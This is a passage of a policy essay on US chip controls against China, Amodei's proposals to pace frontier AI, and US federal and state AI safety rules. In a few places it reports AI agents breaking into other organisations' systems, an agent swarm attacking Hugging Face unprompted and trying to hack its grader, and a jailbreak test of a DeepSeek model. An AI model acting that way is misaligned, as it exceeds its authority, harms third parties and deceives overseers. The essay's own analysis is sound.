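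Under Plan A, chip restrictions bind the United States as well as China. It is less clear whether today's one-sided controls make such an agreement easier to reach. They weaken China's position and may make it more willing to negotiate, or they may convince Beijing that Washington will never accept parity. The United States could reduce that danger by offering the agreement first and imposing controls explicitly as the penalty for refusing. Supporters of the present policy can reply that an agreement is unlikely anyway, and that relaxing the controls would give up the time available under Plan B for a slightly better chance of Plan A.

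### Keeping the lead

Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, which he published only days before the ChinaTalk interview, is about who will have power, and contains no plan to use a lead for safety. Amodei expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could get that many, both countries would have such systems, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them. He therefore considered export controls vital for "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". Because AI systems can help build better ones, he wrote, a temporary lead might become "a durable advantage".

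That possibility makes it harder to use the lead for safety work. If AI systems will soon speed up their own development, the months just before that matter most to a government that wants to stay ahead permanently. Alignment researchers also need those months most. A government that accepted both of Amodei's arguments would have its strongest reason to hurry just when his safety plan required it to slow down.

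A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described chip denial as possibly the most important single measure against AI-enabled dictatorship. The essay contains far more about risk, including the danger that developers lose control of their own systems, but in the part about seizures of power he again based his case for the controls on who holds the technology. He wanted to prevent an authoritarian state from being the first to use AI to build better AI, and he hoped that a coalition of democracies with "predominance" could contain autocracies. He also wanted to limit the power of democratic governments by forbidding them to use AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home.

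Near the end of the essay he returned to the buffer and suggested that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would let democracies build powerful AI more carefully and still beat them comfortably. He did not repeat the figure of six months or say what would start the slower period. For now he favoured "limited rules while we learn" whether the evidence supports stronger ones.

By May 2026 the buffer had become vaguer. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic wrote that a lead of one to two years would give "critical breathing room for democracies to set the rules and norms" of AI. Those rules could include safety rules, but the company didn't set aside any months for alignment or describe a slowdown. In its favourable scenario the lead "is growing" in 2028, whereas a country using up its lead on safety would see it shrink, or at least stop growing.

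Anthropic argued that a lead might make AI safer even without a deliberate pause. When rivals are level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would relieve both pressures. This is plausible, but only if companies worry more about China than about each other. Even without Chinese developers, OpenAI and Google would still compete with Anthropic for customers.

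Anthropic also argued that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, so it would be safer for an American company to get there first. It reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cited tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, which used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a large difference in protection against misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about whether either country's developers could keep control of a far more capable system. Anthropic also sells one of the products that benefit from the comparison.

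People who want to keep the lead for these reasons have not promised to slow down, so they are not breaking a promise if the United States races. But people who care mainly about alignment still have reason to ask what this case for a lead offers them.

### Restricting chips for other reasons

Some supporters of the controls would want them even if nobody had a lead. Silicon Ranch argues that powerful AI is less dangerous in fewer hands, but concedes that people who agree on this will never agree on whose hands. The post compares the policy to nuclear non-proliferation, under which governments stop the spread of weapons but still cooperate on reactor safety and waste.

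The author then suggested that the United States could refuse to sell China any chips but let Chinese companies rent plenty of computing time, with monitoring for dangerous work. Few supporters of a lead would accept this. He thought that current models were well below the dangerous level, so there was little reason yet to hold Chinese ones back. The policy would let China's models improve and might shrink the American lead, but Washington could cut off the supply in an emergency. Amodei also said in 2025 that the supplier could instantly withdraw access to rented chips, but he still wanted large-scale renting to end, and the rule of November 2026 was in line with that position.

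Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They would keep advanced chips from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking them much as governments track the material for nuclear weapons. They rely on deterrence to restrain rival great powers, since a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect others to sabotage its projects. Controls that keep chips from terrorists do not need to put the United States ahead of China.

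Researchers at MIRI have also described how a US government project might race to advanced AI and then use it to control AI development everywhere. They favour an international halt instead, because the race could end in war or in a system that nobody controls. Safety in such a race would depend on what the winner did afterwards, when it might be too late to correct a mistake made during the race.

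The proposals that deal directly with the lead, or with time for safety, differ a good deal in how much they specify:

| Proposal | Time for safety | What starts it | Who decides | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei to ChinaTalk, February 2025 | Perhaps 6 months of a 24-month lead | Not stated | Lawmakers | A law for all Western companies, not yet drafted |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | None set aside | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
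| Amodei, June 2026 | As long as a model takes to pass its tests | A model above a compute threshold | The US government | Compulsory outside tests |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | About 10 years | Advances that alarm Washington | The US and Chinese governments | Inspectors in each other's data centres |

### What safety rules would cost

Opponents of American AI safety laws often say that the country cannot afford them while China is catching up. Alexander responded to this argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. He then estimated how much of that time the leading safety bills would use up.

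California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required fairly little of the largest companies, which would publish their safety policies, protect employees who report violations, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and inform the government if they could. Alexander guessed that such tests might cost a company $25 million, against $25 billion to $75 billion for training a future model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the cost to about 1% of training costs. Outside audits and devices for locating chips, which he expected advocates to request next, might add another 1%. Together, these costs would mean that an American company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could train one 9.8 times the size.

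On Alexander's scale, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, a 2% cost would shorten the lead by three to six days. Selling chips to China would shorten it far more. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress that large exports could reduce the American advantage to about two to one, which on the same scale would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. He harshly criticized David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, for opposing safety rules in the name of the race while working to loosen the export controls.

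He also doubted that the rules would slow the United States relative to China at all. Laws that force companies to secure their models make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. If the United States takes safety seriously, that might strengthen the officials and researchers in China who want their country to do the same. Modest rules now could also prevent a disaster that would lead to much harsher ones.

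Alexander's arithmetic is a good reply to people who say that any regulation will lose the race. It also means that the laws he defended use very little of the lead, since rules that delay companies by a few days give alignment researchers only a few extra days. The laws are useful because of what companies disclose and what the tests find, which might persuade a government to slow development later. Amodei's six months would be a delay 30 to 60 times as long, so its advocates cannot rely on Alexander's figures to show that it would use little of the lead.

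Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He accepted most of Alexander's individual points and thought that chip embargoes were "probably good". His main objection was that a company cannot isolate the burden of compliance from the rest of its work. He noted that about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and he believed that the strain they put on the business far exceeds 2.5% of its output. New procedures slow every round of experiments and may deter talented young researchers. He also worried that rules tend to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008. He doubted that China would be content to follow, since the head of DeepSeek has said that he believes in superintelligence.

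The Facebook comparison is an impression, and Krishnan did not estimate how much AI companies would slow down. If friction cut their pace by a tenth, the United States in the earlier example would reach the dangerous level almost three months later than month 24. That delay would use up nearly half of its six-month lead without chip controls, but less than a quarter of its twelve-month lead with them. So if Krishnan is right about friction, the case for pairing safety rules with chip controls is stronger.

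He said that whether safety rules would lose the race depends on how fast AI progresses, how hard alignment is, how rules affect a company's pace, how many leading developers there are and how long China needs to catch up. If AI can rapidly improve itself and China is close behind, "every month matters" and a real slowdown could be disastrous. If the American advantage is durable, he thought being six months slower might be fine. Amodei's proposal assumes the second case, so it depends heavily on the lead being as long as Amodei supposed.

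### The advocates and deregulation

Leading supporters of chip controls opposed part of the deregulation of 2025. That June, Amodei argued in the *New York Times* against a proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the proposal. Anthropic then supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315. Alexander publicly defended the California and New York bills. The dispute went beyond whether states or Washington should make the rules, because the policy analyst Dean Ball had proposed a federal law that would override state laws and contain many of the same requirements.

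These advocates therefore cared about safety even when it did not restrict China, but they asked for much less at home than their argument for a lead required. SB 53 and the RAISE Act required companies to disclose risks but not to slow down. Anthropic asked for even less in May 2026. Its paper on 2028 credited the Trump administration with championing American AI exports, and recommended closing loopholes in the chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting those exports. None of these three recommendations would have placed a new safety duty on an American company.

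The following month Amodei acknowledged the problem. He said that many safety advocates, including his own company, had so far pursued transparency laws, chip controls and data collection on jobs to keep options open and prepare for a fast response later. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," he wrote. He explained that until recently most politicians and companies had seen AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and that rules written too early might have missed the real dangers.

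The explanation is reasonable, but he said in 2025 that the controls were supposed to allow the United States to be cautious at home. They had been in force for more than three and a half years when he wrote this, and he was still asking Congress for the first binding tests. He also warned that even governments' new steps were at least a year behind the technology. That September he went further and called on the industry to slow down.

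## The US government's case for winning, and its record on safety

Trump administration officials argue that the American lead keeps the country safe, not that it provides time for safety research. They judge proposed rules largely by whether those rules would slow American companies down. But the advocates' plans mostly depend on the US government, so what it does matters to them regardless of its reasons.

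### Why the administration wants to win

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Trump has since shortened this to "whoever wins AI wins". The Washington think tank CNAS reprints the plan's opening passage with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025).

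The argument for winning is stronger than the slogan suggests. A government can supervise only the developers within its reach. American officials can test an American model before its release and question the people who built it, but they can do neither with a model trained in Hangzhou. If the most capable models were Chinese, strict American rules would govern only less capable ones. A rule that caused the United States to lose its lead could therefore leave Americans more exposed to the most dangerous systems and to whatever the Chinese military did with them.

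Officials add that such rules could multiply quickly. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A large company can hire lawyers to deal with fifty sets of rules, but a start-up may give up.

The case is strongest on cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Until a hostile state has an equally good model, American defenders can use theirs to find and repair these vulnerabilities. If a Chinese equivalent arrives eight months later, defenders will have had eight months to do this without American AI companies having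 to slow down. A lead can therefore improve safety by itself when the danger comes from someone else's model, contrary to the second premise of the Chinese argument.

The same reasoning does not work for alignment. If the danger is that developers lose control of their own system, the leading country faces it first and has no earlier example to learn from. The administration's case also assumes that safety rules would slow US developers enough to lose the race. Scott Alexander estimated the delay from the California and New York laws at a few days, although Krishnan thought such estimates were far too low.

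### From Biden's order to Trump's

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some control over industry, to demand information from AI companies. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. At the chip speed in the first section's example, a run of that size would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

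The order did not require permission to train or release a model, and it set no waiting period. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department created at about the same time, had no power to stop a model either. The institute devised tests and relied on companies to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it examine new models before release.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The replacement directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for American leadership. The institute survived because it did not depend on the revoked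 order.

Washington lost a source of information that day, but it did not lose a means of slowing AI development, because Biden had never created one. His administration imposed and tightened the chip controls without ever asking American developers to slow down. Before 2025, too, developers used the months gained by the controls to build more capable models.

The way the government talked about AI changed sharply. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that earlier officials had used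 national security as a pretext for regulation. The centre kept its testing role, with an emphasis on cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and flaws in foreign models.

### The Action Plan's two kinds of research problem

The full plan, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends dozens of actions to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and asks agencies to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related funding. It would exempt many data centres from lengthy environmental review, open federal land to them and expand the electricity grid. If these measures work, American companies will get more compute sooner and speed up, as in the last row of the earlier table.

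The plan's passage on chips describes "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced compute as a matter of national security and geopolitical competition. It recommends features that reveal where a chip is, closer monitoring of buyers, controls on more components of chipmaking machines, and pressure on allies to adopt matching rules. Five months later Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, so the administration did not follow even this part of its plan consistently.

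The plan also concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. That is one of the main reasons alignment is hard. The plan calls for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, to start a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness (making a system hard to trick). It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would look for faults in AI systems.

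The plan also calls for CAISI and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to publish guidance on evaluating models, and for other agencies to build test sites. CAISI would work with developers to examine their frontier models for national-security risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warmly welcomed these proposals. Its *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* places the call for investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the document.

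That is generous, given that these are only a few of the plan's dozens of recommendations. The plan calls for the research because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and the government wants breakthroughs that would let it use AI more fully. This is a good reason to fund interpretability, but it makes safety research a way to deploy AI sooner and gives nobody grounds to wait until the research succeeds.

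The plan includes both halves of the policy that advocates of buying time want, chip controls and research, but never connects them. Neither the passage on chips nor the one on research proposes giving researchers more time.

### What the government has paid for

The plan made recommendations but provided no money. The clearest figure for what followed is the budget of the testing centre, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

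The US government commits more money to making and using AI than to its testing centre. In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion to spread AI through government-backed science, even though overall federal research funding was due to fall the following year (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A year earlier, the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and $200 million would fund the testing centre for twenty years.

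The export-control budget is an even closer comparison, because the Bureau of Industry and Security is in the same department as CAISSI. According to a summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* bill, the bureau would get $414.2 million, 41 times the centre's current allocation.

| Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Current allocation |
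| Export controls of all kinds | $414.2 million | Senate bill for 2027 |
| AI contracts with four companies | Up to $800 million | Pentagon awards, July 2025 |
| AI in federal science | $5 billion | Pledge, July 2026 |

These sums are not strictly comparable. The bureau polices exports of many goods besides chips, the Pentagon figure is a maximum, and pledged money may take years to be spent. DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies also fund work that makes AI more reliable, so $10 million understates the federal effort on safety. But these qualifications are too small to remove the imbalance. Even spread over ten years, the $5 billion would come to fifty times the centre's budget each year.

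The centre has had trouble with staff as well as money. The administration fired a new director within days of his hiring in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has since relied on an acting head who also runs its parent institute. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would answer to the president's science adviser and his cyber director. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff were already answering to them informally. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that access to Trump could bring the centre more influence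 and money. Both could happen, but when an evaluator does not publish its findings, outsiders have little way of telling which has.

In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, it would prevent a president from abolishing the centre by executive order. Congress would still have to provide the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending.

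### The attempt to stop state laws

With no binding federal rules, the states are the main regulators of American AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law uses Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Most of the leading companies are based in California, so the law covers much of the industry.

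New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators first passed would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations, and the final law resembles California's. Illinois legislators took up a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026.

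The White House has tried several times to block state laws of this kind. After the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing them, Trump issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order rests on the claim that AI leadership will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

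In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and therefore have no force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. No court has yet tested this argument. When xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

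Officials say this campaign is meant to prevent fifty conflicting sets of state rules, and a single national standard would be simpler. But their response to a Utah bill suggests that they also object to mild rules. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblowers' rights, duties that overlap heavily with California's. The White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

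The argument for uniformity would be stronger if Washington had adopted a federal standard to replace the states' laws. Members of both parties have tried to write one. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks for models above 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from adding their own requirements in those areas.

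Then, in November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan began rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Amodei's two arguments pull a government in opposite directions once companies are using AI this way, and officials would at least learn from an audit that this had begun.

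### The review order of 2026

Mythos frightened parts of the administration into reconsidering. That spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a plan for the government to examine frontier models before release. Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the examination compulsory. The draft that reached Trump in late May made it voluntary and gave officials up to 90 days for it.

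Trump did not sign the draft AI executive order as planned. The White House cancelled the ceremony after a night of pressure from prominent technology figures. One of them, David Sacks, reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

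This episode supports the Chinese argument more directly than any other. A president who believed that the United States was ahead gave that lead as his reason for postponing a voluntary safety review. Advocates of chip controls hope that a lead will instead make Washington confident enough to be careful.

On June 2 he signed a nearly identical order with the period cut to 30 days. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark of cyber-attack capability to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered by the order. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out requiring a license to develop or release a model.

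Thirty days is the maximum review period, and a company can offer no time at all. Training can also continue during the review. The benchmark measures what a model can do to computer networks, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether its developers can control it. Under Trump's order the government requests the model itself, whereas under Biden's it requested only test results, but Trump's order compels companies to do less.

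Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR report, described the order as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. That is true compared with 2025, but the administration also retreated from its own first draft. By then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to submit models to CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The industry was therefore willing to have its models tested, at least for short examinations. Officials settled the new framework's details in August but did not release them, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported, so the public cannot check how thorough the tests are.

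### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On September 29 Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

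The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and after release, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the findings and make sure any faults are fixed.

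The Accord's mention of alignment during training is a real advance on the June order, which dealt with cyber-attacks and applied only when a model was close to release. But no law enforces the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The government does not appoint the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no common testing method.

The Accord has poor answers to the questions facing anyone who advocates using the lead. It sets aside no time for safety, names no finding that would stop a training run, and leaves every decision to the companies. If an auditor found a serious fault, the company could keep training while it looked for a fix. The text does say that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later, and a law would matter more than the signatures.

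At the launch, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI*, 2026). The Force has 120 days to recommend what part Washington should play in regulating AI. It asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological dangers, and "model control and accountability", according to the conservative site RedState (*Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). The last topic is the closest to alignment.

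Other parts of the government kept to the older position. In November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), from the newsletter The White Rabbit Report, quotes the founding memo and says that the task force absorbed the unit set up to challenge state AI laws and will advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". If so, the department has combined AI crime enforcement with the campaign against state safety rules.

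In early December the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in Washington, Fiefia, Butler and the head of a technology trade group agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it. Fiefia, newly elected to Utah's state senate, plans to bring his bill back.

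### How well the Chinese description fits

Xiao Qian's claim that Washington moved from safety towards strategic competition fairly describes 2025. The titles of the two presidents' orders, Vance's speech and the Action Plan's opening all support it. But it gives Biden's officials too much credit, because they also let American companies train models as fast as they could. The more damaging charge is that neither administration has used any of the lead to slow down.

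Yuyuan Tantian correctly reported the cut from 90 days to 30. The account concluded that Washington repeatedly gives way on safety to protect its dominance. That conclusion fits Trump's stated reason for shelving the May draft better than it fits anything the account cited.

Chinese critics overstate their case when they treat the United States as having a single policy. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws almost unanimously, the governors of both large Democratic states signed safety laws that the White House disliked, and a Utah Republican fought his own party's administration over another such law. The charge that Washington ignores safety is also wrong. The Action Plan called for serious safety research, and government testers examine American models.

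A description of Washington based only on the deregulation of 2025 is now out of date. Since then, California has begun enforcing disclosure rules, the White House has asked for access to models, and six executives have promised outside audits. These steps let governments and auditors see more of what companies are doing, and that information might one day persuade a president to order a delay. But none of them requires a company to delay training its next model. The buying-time argument depends on such a delay, and in that respect the Chinese description of Washington was still accurate in December 2026.

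A defender of the administration could answer that the government is saving its lead for later. This answer would be more convincing if any official had said what would cause the government to use it. The Super Intelligence Force could explain this in its report, due in early 2027.

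## The 2026 proposals to slow down and the Chinese response

The Chinese argument was harder to defend in the autumn of 2026 than during the deregulation of the year before. In September Dario Amodei, who had defended chip controls since early 2025 as a way to buy time for safety, said American companies should begin to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported him. Critics who thought American developers would only use a lead to race had to explain why the heads of three of those companies were now calling for a slowdown.

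### From the open letter to the September essay

Amodei called his proposal pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The term was already in use. In July the signatories of an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had asked governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask anyone to slow down. AI Futures Project suggested that in practice it might be better to start with domestic rules, although its own Plan A begins with an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

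Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, made the larger request: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being told to, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

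He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have faults that researchers can examine, so extra time would be more useful now. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

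Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

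Amodei called evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace development. Without verification, OpenAI has no reason to give up three months because of a press release from Anthropic. The slowdown itself would come from the second and third steps, which Anthropic could not take alone.

### A slowdown that depends on chip controls

In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to tighten the chip controls. He wanted the United States to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, and he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. He expected these measures to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs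 driven by commercial interests* (2026).

The controls and the slowdown depend on each other more than the Chinese coverage reflected. Amodei said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while preserving their lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a one-year American slowdown would use up all of a twelve-month lead. A two-year slowdown would turn a six-month lead into an 18-month deficit. Amodei therefore needs tighter controls or Chinese cooperation to get the time he wants.

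This is the complete buying-time argument, including a slowdown. But Amodei expected the controls to widen the lead over three to five years, and the swarm he feared was at most a year away. Any slowdown in 2027 would therefore have to draw mostly on the existing lead.

Two later analyses suggest that the lead would last longer than this arithmetic implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They copy methods that American companies have already proved and learn from American models, so they would lose some speed if the Americans slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies instead on the American advantage in compute, which he puts at about nine to one. Both conclude that the American lead is large enough to allow pacing,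 and ChinaTalk adds that the United States might not need an agreement with China. On Parrack's reasoning, the chip controls would still be essential because they protect the compute advantage that makes pacing possible.

Trump rejected the proposal within two days, and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. He admitted to CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

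### The law Amodei proposed in November

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) appeared on November 30, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. It sets out five principles for a federal law and lists the steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) describes the principles in detail. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the whole idea, has the fullest list of Anthropic's steps.

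| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's nearest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Assessments before more powerful training runs, with sign-off by a senior officer |
| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and government power to block a model | No general release of new frontier models until the company gets better at detecting misuse |
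| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders | Evaluators already at work |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors | A wait of 14 days, with safety research exempt |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching progress on safety | Training of the next model put off by at least six weeks |

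The second principle goes well beyond the law Amodei proposed in June, which would have let the government block only a model's release. Under the November version, the government could also stop training and internal use. ChinaTalk points out that delaying release alone is not pacing, because capabilities keep growing at the same rate out of public view.

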